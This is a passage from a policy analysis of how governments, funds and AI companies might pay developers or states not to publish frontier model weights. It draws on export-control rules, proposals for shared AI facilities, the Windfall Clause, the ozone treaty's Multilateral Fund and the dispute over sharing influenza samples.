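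No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank or given up enrichment because of it. Iran kept enriching. Its officials had long argued that foreign promises of fuel were unreliable, partly because Iran had invested in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and never received its share of the uranium. The UAE did renounce enrichment, but in a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, before the IAEA's board had approved the bank.

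The IAEA's fuel bank may have reassured countries that were never going to say so publicly, so the lack of a visible effect doesn't show that it failed. The commercial uranium market also works well enough that few countries needed reassuring. Countries can use the bank without giving up their right to enrich uranium, which the IAEA made clear after several developing countries feared that the bank would become an excuse to limit that right. The UAE's agreement is closer to a payment for restraint, because American cooperation depended on its promise not to enrich. But the UAE had no enrichment plant, so it gave up less than a developer or state would by agreeing not to release a finished model.

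A similar bank for AI would be much harder to run. Low-enriched uranium from one supplier is as good as another's, and it keeps for decades. A bank of closed models would need computing power to run them, and new models every few months from companies that compete with each other.

In one respect, states give up less under the AI bargain than under a nuclear fuel guarantee. An enrichment plant is itself the danger, so a fuel guarantee has to be convincing enough to stop a country from building one. But a state that doubts an access guarantee can train its own frontier model as insurance and still keep its side of the deal, as long as it does not publish the weights.

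## Can chips and shared computing facilities buy restraint?

A state that does not trust a promise of access to a closed model may prefer the means to build and run its own. Payers can offer it computing power, or compute, by letting it buy chips for its own data centres or by giving it time on machines that somebody else controls.

Owned chips are usually worth more to the recipient, because it can use them for anything, including training its next open model. The payers also lose most of their leverage once they deliver the chips. They can refuse to sell the recipient more, and the old chips will be out of date in a few years, but if the recipient publishes a model before then, it still keeps the chips.

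Payers can stop supplying machine time at any moment. The operator of a shared facility can see how large a job is, ask what it is for and refuse the next one. But the operator can't tell from a training run whether the customer will publish the weights, because the computation is the same either way. Once the customer has a copy, the operator can punish a release only by refusing further machine time. Keeping the weights in the facility prevents the customer from publishing them, but the customer then gets little more than API access to a model trained on its own data, and the operator can cut that off too.

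### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States made the most detailed attempt to exchange chips for promises in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries.

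Companies from eighteen close allies, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips without a licence or a cap. They had to certify that they would not resell the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a controlled model. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Macau and for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

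Every other country, from Poland to the UAE, faced a cap. The bureau set it at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts this at about 50,000 chips. There were several ways around the cap:

- **Small orders.** One buyer could receive about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's total.
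- **Approved local companies.** A company that passed a security review got its own allowance in each country, rising from about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep such companies about twelve months behind the largest training clusters.
- **Approved cloud companies from allied countries.** They could build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. They could put no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

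A government could double its country's cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. According to the White House, this meant aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. The government did not have to promise anything about the weights of models its companies trained.

The doubled cap is still a useful model for a payment for restraint, because it tied a set number of chips to a specific promise. That promise could easily have included a clause on frontier weights alongside those on security. But the reward was only permission to buy another 50,000 chips, so it was valuable only to a country that wanted more than its first 50,000.

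The offer also gave no incentive to the countries with the strongest open models. France, the home of Mistral, could already buy as many chips as it wanted. China could buy almost none, and no promise by its government would have changed that. Only the countries in between could gain by giving assurances.

### How many chips it takes to train an open model

The caps would have been a weak restraint on open release even if everyone had obeyed them. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 chips in about two months, which implies roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The table shows how long the chips permitted under the rule's various allowances would have taken to match that, and to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the bureau's controls on model weights began. It assumes that every chip works on the same model and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations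 a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

| Allowance | Chips | Time to match V3 | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One buyer's yearly orders without a licence | 1,700 | 56 days | 4.7 years |
| One country's cap | 50,000 | 2 days | 58 days |
| One country's doubled cap | 100,000 | 1 day | 29 days |
| One approved company in one country by 2027 | 320,000 | 7 hours | 9 days |

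No country would devote all its chips to one training run, and the calculation leaves out failed experiments, which can use more computing power than the final run. Still, a single buyer could have trained a model of V3's size with few enough chips to need no licence under the bureau's rule, which came out a week before R1.

Withholding chips has a limited effect. Caps can stop a country from training the very largest models, but a model somewhat behind the frontier takes far fewer chips, and a country that already has enough chips for such a model will not give up much to get more.

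### Publishing needed no licence

The rule also added an entry to the control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights abroad, and the bureau would normally refuse one unless the recipient was in an allied country. Companies based in allied countries could receive the weights without a licence, even at most of their sites elsewhere, if they met security conditions. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

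The bureau exempted published weights from control. It also exempted any closed model that a developer had made by further training a published one, provided the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. Closed models less capable than the best published model were exempt too, since nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. One developer's release could therefore free its competitors' closed weights from control.

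Suppose an Emirati developer had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on American chips. Under the rule, it would have needed a licence to install the model at a Brazilian hospital, and the bureau would probably have refused it. The developer could have published the weights without a licence, and the hospital could then have downloaded them. It could also have served the hospital through an API, on which the rule placed no new restrictions.

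Closed developers could still sell to nearly everyone through an API, so their incentive to publish stayed fairly small. The rule mainly raised the release gain, G, for developers whose foreign customers insisted on running the model themselves, and even those developers would have given up licence fees by publishing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately exempted open weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The benefits it cited included safety research by small groups and translation tools built by small companies. It also relied on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, which described both benefits and risks to national security. The bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks.

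### What governs chip exports now

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American allies. Some allies objected to how the rule ranked them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members that border Russia or Belarus, would feel bitterly slighted. A payer that offers its allies different amounts of computing power should expect the same complaint.

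The department promised a replacement, but for eighteen months it mostly relied on older licensing rules, new guidance and individual deals such as those with the UAE and Qatar. The full-stack export packages promoted sales of American chips without asking for restraint over weights. Washington also asked for money rather than restraint when it relaxed its restrictions on China, the most important holdout. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers there if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

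The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which came into force on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and with it the worldwide licence requirement. Exporters again need licences to send advanced chips to China, the Gulf states and certain other countries. They now also need them for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Poland no longer faces a cap, so the United States can no longer offer to raise it.

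The department also removed ECCN 4E091, which had restricted exports of closed weights but not open ones. The government can still restrict a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

The most important change for Chinese laboratories restricts rented computing. They could not easily import the best American chips, but could use them remotely in other countries' data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one, and that the requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such a customer after buying its chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as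 those that choose what shoppers see, is exempt.

By the same arithmetic as in the table, 760 chips could match V3's training in about four months. A laboratory might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers.

### Renting machines to Chinese laboratories

The bureau says it will decide these applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them. It could therefore approve a laboratory's use of foreign machines on condition that the laboratory keeps its frontier weights private. This would be a new use of the licence, because the main provisions that Morrison Foerster describes deal with who uses the chips and where, not what happens to the weights.

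Such a deal could be cheap for the payers. In the earlier example of a laboratory the size of Z.ai, the middle estimate of G was $30 million a year. With a closed model, the laboratory would charge 1.5 times the open price and spend half its API revenue on serving customers. Suppose a chip shortage forces it to turn away $120 million of business. If the payers let it rent foreign machines at cost while it keeps its weights private, it will earn that $120 million and pay $60 million for the machines. The offer is worth $60 million to the laboratory, twice its G, and the payers spend nothing.

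The offer is worth so much only because American restrictions have made computing hardware scarce for the laboratory, so Beijing may not see it as an inducement. The sum also omits the risk to the payers that more computing power might help the laboratory train better models or do work for China's armed forces.

The licence could limit the laboratory to running finished models, but that would only partly help. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the better ones. An operator would have trouble telling much of this work from ordinary customer use.

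It's also uncertain how much the Chinese government wants its companies to depend on American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. A laboratory might value foreign chips at far more than their price even if its government would rather it didn't have them. But the government has let companies rent computing abroad, which weakens demand for Chinese chips less than importing foreign ones does.

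The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also led American trade talks with China in 2025, so the people who would have to negotiate a wider bargain already help shape the chip rules.

### Proposals for shared facilities

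Several proposals since 2023 go further and would move frontier training into facilities that states run jointly. None has become a working institution.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats access to chips as the main reward for joining. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would then train frontier models together. They would start with a pilot project and seek agreements with adversaries only in the last phase. Belfield argues that controls on chips can work because the industry is concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

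Belfield's scheme could come to require non-release through its domestic rules. Regulators might eventually have to approve the deployment of high-risk models, and could refuse to let a developer publish one. A country would then have to restrain its developers to keep importing chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan becomes much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training reduce the need for large concentrations of chips, and V3 is already some evidence of that change.

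*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training above a limit. The paper suggests 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3. Members would also deny chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. All countries could join, and the United States and China might lead, but fewer countries would take part in the most sensitive research. The facility would keep its systems off the internet and have some of the tightest security in the world.

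Under MAGIC, a state would give up the right to train frontier models at all, not just the right to publish them. In return it would get a say in how AI develops and a share of the results, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. Discoveries work well as payment in kind because sharing them with one more country costs almost nothing. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention, but only in a footnote, a "compute bank" that members could use remotely while its operators monitored what they did. This is close to supervised machine time. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the training ban, on which the rest of the proposal depends.

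People who call for a "CERN for AI" often want model weights to be released openly. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, and its founding convention says that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit organisation, petitioned for an international facility with about 100,000 AI chips to train open-source models. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for a different reason, which is that physicists have to go there to use its equipment. A government that offers to join a CERN for AI should probably say whether it means open publication or centralised access before discussing the budget.

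*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty that offers supervision without a shared laboratory. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. It would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. Countries could keep using current, safe AI applications.

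The draft's main limits are on training and research, so it would prevent future frontier releases by stopping anyone from making the models. It would do less to stop a developer from releasing a model it has already finished. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

| Proposal | Who may join | Who holds the weights | Is non-release a term? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
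| Belfield's partnership | The United States, its allies and companies, perhaps adversaries later | The partnership, in secured facilities | Indirectly, if regulators refuse to approve a release |
| MAGIC | All states, with fewer in sensitive research | The central facility | Yes in effect, because members may not train frontier models elsewhere |
| LAION's CERN for AI | An international group of public funders | Everyone | No, the aim is to publish |
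| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Existing developers | Yes in effect for new frontier models, because nobody may train them |

MAGIC and the MIRI draft would restrict much more than the release of weights, so they are poor guides to the price of non-release alone. An agreement that let developers keep training models and selling access should cost much less. But the weights could still be stolen, or released by developers who broke the agreement, and a ban on training largely avoids those risks.

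### Public computing today pays for release

Governments already share a lot of computing power, and some make the recipients publish. In 2024 EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, divided eight million hours of machine time among four companies. It expected the winners either to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their findings. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, published the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model in 2025. Swiss universities trained the Apertus model on a national supercomputer and released its weights, data and code. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million in August 2025 for fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

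These bargains reward release, but they also show that a provider of computing time can attach terms to the resulting weights. As with other subsidies for openness, anyone who wanted the developer to withhold the model would have to replace the grant or persuade the public funder to change its terms.

None of these models was near the frontier, so payers have little reason to interfere with them. Europe's planned AI gigafactories could change this. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for several of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, likened the partnership behind the plan to a CERN for AI and said it would let scientists and companies of all sizes develop very large models. The Commission presented the gigafactories as a way for Europe to catch up and did not ask for restraint in return.

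By the table's arithmetic, 100,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in a month, and newer chips would be faster. Public money could therefore help train a frontier model whose developer then releases the weights. People who consider this dangerous could ask the funders to require developers to publish models below some level of capability and keep more capable ones private. Putting this requirement in the first contracts would be far easier than renegotiating after a developer had planned its business around release.

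### Would machine time make a state independent?

A state may want independence for several reasons, and computing time addresses some of them well. The state can use a shared facility to train a model in its own language, on data its ministries have chosen, and to give its engineers experience with large training runs. That might satisfy a government that mainly dislikes the way foreign models handle its language or history.

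A shared facility does much less for a government that fears a cutoff. If the weights remain in the facility, the operator can turn off the model, as Anthropic turned off Fable in June. A vote in the facility's management would help, since the state could object before a decision is made. But the country where the machines are located can seize them or order the staff to stop work. If that country is the United States, the other members depend on Washington much as they would if they bought access from an American company.

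A state could insist on holding the weights itself and running the model at home, which takes few chips (at least 64 for Kimi K3). Matching V3's training would take about four years on 64 H100s and about six months on 500. Payers could therefore let a state own a few hundred chips, enough to keep essential public services running, while it did its large training runs in the shared facility. The state would have to accept slower service in an emergency, because a few hundred chips could not serve a whole country's ordinary demand.

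Under this arrangement the state could survive a cutoff, but it could also publish the model at any time. The payers would rely on its wish for more machine time. That may be enough for a government that expects to train a better model at the shared facility every year, but it is likely to fail if the government decides it has learned enough to manage alone.

The bargain would suit a country such as the UAE better than China. A country with few laboratories and a language that foreign developers neglect would get a better model than it could train alone, and would give up only the release of its weights, which may be worth little to it. China already trains frontier models and is building its own chip industry, which CSIS judged to be at least one or two generations behind Nvidia. Computing time at a shared facility would be useful to Chinese laboratories while that gap lasts. But their government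 would have to accept foreign supervision in return for the use of machines it hopes to replace, and it would probably treat the arrangement as a temporary supply of compute.

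## Could a share of AI profits compensate for not releasing?

Money is easier to transfer than chips or model access, because the payer doesn't need an export licence or have to keep a service running. It could come from the companies that sell closed models, which gain customers when fewer free models compete with theirs. Several people have proposed that AI companies share their future profits with the world, though for reasons that have little to do with open weights.

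### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. It suggests a threshold of about 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Companies would sign voluntarily, before any had a serious prospect of earning that much, but the promise would then bind them. The money would go, for example, to poorer countries or to people who had lost their jobs to AI.

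O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, propose a schedule that works like income tax brackets:

| Part of the company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share given away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 per cent of its profit.

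World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed about $120 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and would owe 1 per cent of the profit above that threshold. Companies that live mainly by selling AI models are far below it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11 per cent, which implies a quarterly profit of less than $2 billion. Without such adjustments, Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year. Even a company with a yearly profit of $300 billion would owe only $1.8 billion.

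The clause was meant to be cheap to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments at roughly 10 per cent a year, they estimated the expected cost of signing at about $650 million. They used this low figure to argue that American company directors could lawfully agree to the clause, since courts judge a gift by its expected cost at the time, not its eventual size. But because the promise will probably never fall due, it is also worth little to the recipient. Even in this optimistic case, the whole clause would be worth less than the $3 billion used earlier to illustrate the release gain, G.

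Investors may not consider the Windfall Clause cheap either. A forum comment on the proposal, under the heading "The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms", points out that investors value a company by its future profits, and the clause takes its share in the cases where those profits are largest.

### What companies have pledged

No leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019. Its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any profit beyond the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the caps when it reorganised in October 2025 and instead gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the shares, which may prove to be worth more. But anyone abroad who had been counting on the excess profits had no contract to enforce.

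The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since committed $1 billion to expanding its grants, according to the Associated Press report *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026).

Anthropic made a larger pledge in October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company says it will commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the stake worth nearly $50 billion. The announcement also counts older pledges. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes it as saying that the co-founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their shares, and that about half the employees take part in a scheme where the company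 matches the shares they pledge. These pledges and the new fund together come to roughly 20 per cent of the company.

As under the Windfall Clause, the fund's share can grow with the company. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, but it is not required to. Recipients have no say in the board's decision, and the founders cannot make it alone because a separate trust generally elects a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

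The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike an American foundation, it does not have to pay out 5 per cent of its assets each year. Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, as saying the announcement reflects "more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic has mentioned large donations to non-profits and payments to "specific populations", but has promised nothing to any particular country.

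A company with this loose structure could be useful to someone who wanted to pay others not to release AI weights, because it can fund recipients that a charity could not, which might include a foreign laboratory.

A payment for restraint may also be easier to enforce than a gift. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis, finds that differences between English and Delaware law could make a Windfall Clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom. English courts generally do not enforce a promise made for nothing in return, unless it is made by deed. Restraint can count as something given in return. In 1891 New York's highest court upheld a young man's claim to $5,000 that his uncle had promised him for not drinking, smoking, swearing or gambling until he was 21. A promise to keep weights private could count in the same way, unless the court considered the contract an unlawful restraint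 on competition.

### A late payment against an immediate gain

Suppose a payer promises a laboratory $1 billion in ten years if the payer is then making windfall profits, and the laboratory thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the promise is worth about $39 million today. That is more than $30 million, the middle estimate of G for a laboratory the size of Z.ai.

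But 10 per cent is a low discount rate for such a laboratory. Z.ai and MiniMax both spend many times their gross profit on research, so either might go out of business or have to raise money on poor terms long before the payment arrived. At 30 per cent a year, the promise is worth only $7 million to the laboratory.

The recipient might also doubt that the payer would keep its word. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI benefits in negotiations, warns that very advanced AI might let the leading country break almost any commitment with few consequences. Windfall profits would probably arrive in roughly those conditions, so the payer would be at its most powerful when payment came due, and the recipient would already have kept its side of the bargain for years.

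Shares in a listed company would solve the problem of delay, because the holdout could sell them at any time. They would also give it a stake in the success of closed models. If it held $1 billion of Anthropic's shares and expected its own release to lower their price by 3 per cent, publishing would cost it $30 million, enough to cancel the middle estimate of G. But one more open model might lower the price by much less than that. The holdout could also sell its shares the day before publishing, or bet on the price falling. The payer could forbid it to sell for several years, but that would delay the payment again.

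Some theoretical work supports the idea that sharing profits makes companies more careful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled a race to build very powerful AI in which companies could agree to share profits by signing the clause. The companies rarely wanted to withdraw once they had learned each other's capabilities. These companies are all competing for the same prize, and sharing it makes cutting corners less tempting. But a developer that publishes weights to attract users has a different motive, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do.

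There is little reason to wait for a windfall before paying a small laboratory. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), which is about four thousand times a $30 million payment. Contractual commitments of $70.7 billion due within a year will take up most of that money, but the company could still pay $30 million. A share of future profits makes more sense for a very large payment to a state, which can wait longer than a start-up and may want more than any company could pay today.

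### Global AI funds

Governments and charities have proposed or started several international funds for AI since 2025. The largest of the UN proposals is a Global Fund for AI. An advisory body recommended such a fund in 2024, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called for one. In February 2026 he said its target was $3 billion, for skills, data and computing power in developing countries.

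| Fund | Size | Contributors | Recipients | Condition on releasing weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Fund for AI (UN proposal) | $3 billion sought | Governments, companies and foundations, voluntarily | Developing countries | None announced |
| Africa AI Fund (proposed in Kigali, April 2025) | $60 billion sought | Governments, investors and charities | African countries and companies | None announced |
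| AI for Development (November 2025) | $1 billion | The United Arab Emirates | African countries | None announced |
| Current AI (February 2025) | $400 million pledged, $2.5 billion sought | France, foundations and companies | Projects in the public interest | None against release; it supports open technology |

Most of this money would go to countries that could not train a frontier model in the next few years. The holdouts are mainly Chinese and American companies. France contributes to one of the funds, and the UAE, whose institutes publish weights, is paying for another. A state that gives away $1 billion is unlikely to change its policy to receive development aid.

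The funds are large enough to pay at least the companies. Paying twelve laboratories with a G of $30 million each would cost $360 million a year, or about $2 billion at the high estimate of $168 million each. But none of this money depends on withholding weights. A country that will receive $50 million whether or not its laboratories publish their weights gains nothing by stopping them. The value of an offer, V, includes only what the recipient would lose by releasing.

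A condition against releasing weights would be easy to write into a benefit-sharing agreement. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close, treating the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities as one of three pillars of benefit sharing, alongside redistribution and technology transfer. But if the condition applied only to each country's own frontier models, most recipients could meet it without doing anything. If payments to everyone stopped whenever anyone published a frontier model, a hundred governments would have a reason to press the Chinese government to prevent releases. They would also have good reason to resent a scheme that cut their aid because of a Chinese company's actions.

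Many recipients want open weights, which the payers would be trying to prevent. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, write that poorer countries want control over AI, and that past efforts to share the benefits of technology have rarely reduced imbalances of power. A ministry can do more with a downloadable model once it has a grant for computing power and engineers. A fund without conditions could therefore increase demand for open weights.

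*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that money might not be enough to secure a large concession. If Washington wanted China to stop developing very advanced AI, the essay argues, it might have to share power as well as benefits, for instance by giving China some control over how the leading models are used. Not publishing weights is a much smaller concession, so money might still be enough to secure it.

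### The Multilateral Fund of the ozone treaty

The best precedent for paying countries to give up a technology comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It limited the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. China and India stayed out at first. Both planned to make many more refrigerators, and their CFCs could have offset much of other countries' cuts. They objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused.

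In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The money was one reason to join. Another was that members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out would have become expensive.

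The fund promised to meet the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. For a factory that used CFCs, the calculation was roughly:

incremental cost = new equipment + extra running costs for a limited time − savings

Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year. To stop using them, it needs $1.1 million of new equipment and will spend an extra $250,000 on substitute chemicals during the period the rules allow, but it will save $50,000 on maintenance. Its incremental cost is $1.3 million, or $13 for each kilogram of CFCs it stops using. This is just under $13.76, the ceiling that the fund set for household refrigerators in 1995. If a multinational company from a rich country owns 30 per cent of the factory, the fund leaves out that share and pays $910,000. If the factory buys bigger machines than it had before, it has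 to pay for the improvement itself.

Factories that made the chemicals needed a different approach, because many would close rather than switch to making something else. Auditors examined the plants, and the fund's executive committee then negotiated a total payment with each government. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production by 2010. In 2013 it agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end, by 2030, most production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many products.

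The fund has paid out more than $4 billion since 1991, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Developing countries had stopped nearly all production and use of CFCs by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Trade restrictions and the substitutes that chemical companies had found also helped, but few people think China and India would have moved as quickly without the fund.

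Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. The ozone layer's recovery was only slightly delayed, because each tonne does limited damage. A similar crackdown after a developer published AI weights could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

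The fund's political arrangements may be as useful a model for an AI deal as its financial terms. The United States supplied about a fifth of the money and China received more of it than any other country, but neither government had to treat this as a bribe. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the executive committee, and decisions need a majority of both groups. The Chinese government might accept money from a similar body even if it would lose face by taking it from Washington.

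### Could auditors calculate the cost of not releasing?

A laboratory that keeps its weights private can still sell access to its model, much as a refrigerator factory can still make refrigerators after switching to a different chemical. The extra cost of the change is G, so the fund's formula could in principle apply.

In the middle case of the earlier example, the laboratory earns $60 million from its API if it releases the model and $90 million if it does not, because it can charge more. The fund would count that $30 million as a saving. On the other side are $60 million of less tangible benefits from openness, such as outside improvements and easier recruitment. The payment depends on how much of this the auditors believe:

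| Share of the other benefits that auditors accept | Incremental cost | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −$30m | Nothing |
| Half | $0 | Nothing |
| All | $30m | $30m |

Auditors could check sales records and server prices, but not how many good ideas outsiders would have had. If they were strict, the laboratory would get nothing and would publish its weights, but if they were generous, it would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. They would also have to guess the price a closed model could command, and G depends on that guess more than on anything else.

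The ozone fund could avoid much of this because it dealt with thousands of fairly similar factories, so it could learn what a conversion usually cost and set a ceiling for each industry. By contrast, perhaps a dozen laboratories could release a frontier model, and each new model changes what the last one was worth.

It would also be harder to establish what a laboratory would have done without payment than it was for a factory, which had years of receipts for CFCs. If a laboratory had released the weights of its last five models, the payers could reasonably assume that it would release those of the sixth too. They could also use download figures and other companies' hosting of its earlier models to estimate how many users it would lose by withholding them. If a laboratory had never released a model's weights, the payers would have to rely on its own account of what it had planned.

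The agreements to close chemical plants are probably a better guide than the formula for factories. China had a limited number of CFC producers, and the executive committee negotiated one sum for all of them after an audit. Auditors could likewise establish the easily verified losses of a few laboratories, and the two sides could bargain over the rest. But the Chinese government could also ask to be paid for lost prestige and influence abroad, which the ozone fund's rules provided no way to value.

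## What do the pathogen-sharing negotiations show?

The ozone treaty's fund paid countries to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals. Since 2006, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) have been negotiating a different kind of bargain, in which countries hand over samples of dangerous viruses and get vaccines or money in return. An AI bargain would instead reward developers and states for not releasing model weights. But in both cases one side gives up something it can't get back, in return for a share of a technology that others control.

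### Indonesia withholds its viruses

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades, national laboratories sent them to a WHO network without charge, and companies could get them from the network for free. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) describes how Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, broke with this practice in late 2006. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and WHO acknowledged patent applications on modified versions of shared viruses, made without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected that companies in rich countries were turning its viruses into products its own people could not afford.

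WHO needed Indonesia's samples to track changes in the virus and to keep tests and trial vaccines up to date. No law clearly required Indonesia to send them. WHO's network relied on custom, and the International Health Regulations then in force did not cover influenza. Revised regulations took effect in June 2007 and required countries to share "public health information". The United States argued that this included samples, which the text doesn't mention. Fidler concluded that the legal arguments might matter less than the fact that Indonesia had the viruses.

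In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccines, but this did not end Indonesia's refusal to share samples. In May WHO's member states asked the organisation to set up an international vaccine stockpile and draft new terms for sharing viruses and benefits. Indonesia sent some samples in September, but Garrett and Fidler (2007), in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, considered the basic dispute unresolved.

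Indonesia got negotiations started by withholding samples, after years of complaints about vaccine access had failed to do so. The move also alarmed Western governments, which did not want to set a precedent by giving in to "viral blackmail", according to *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests*.

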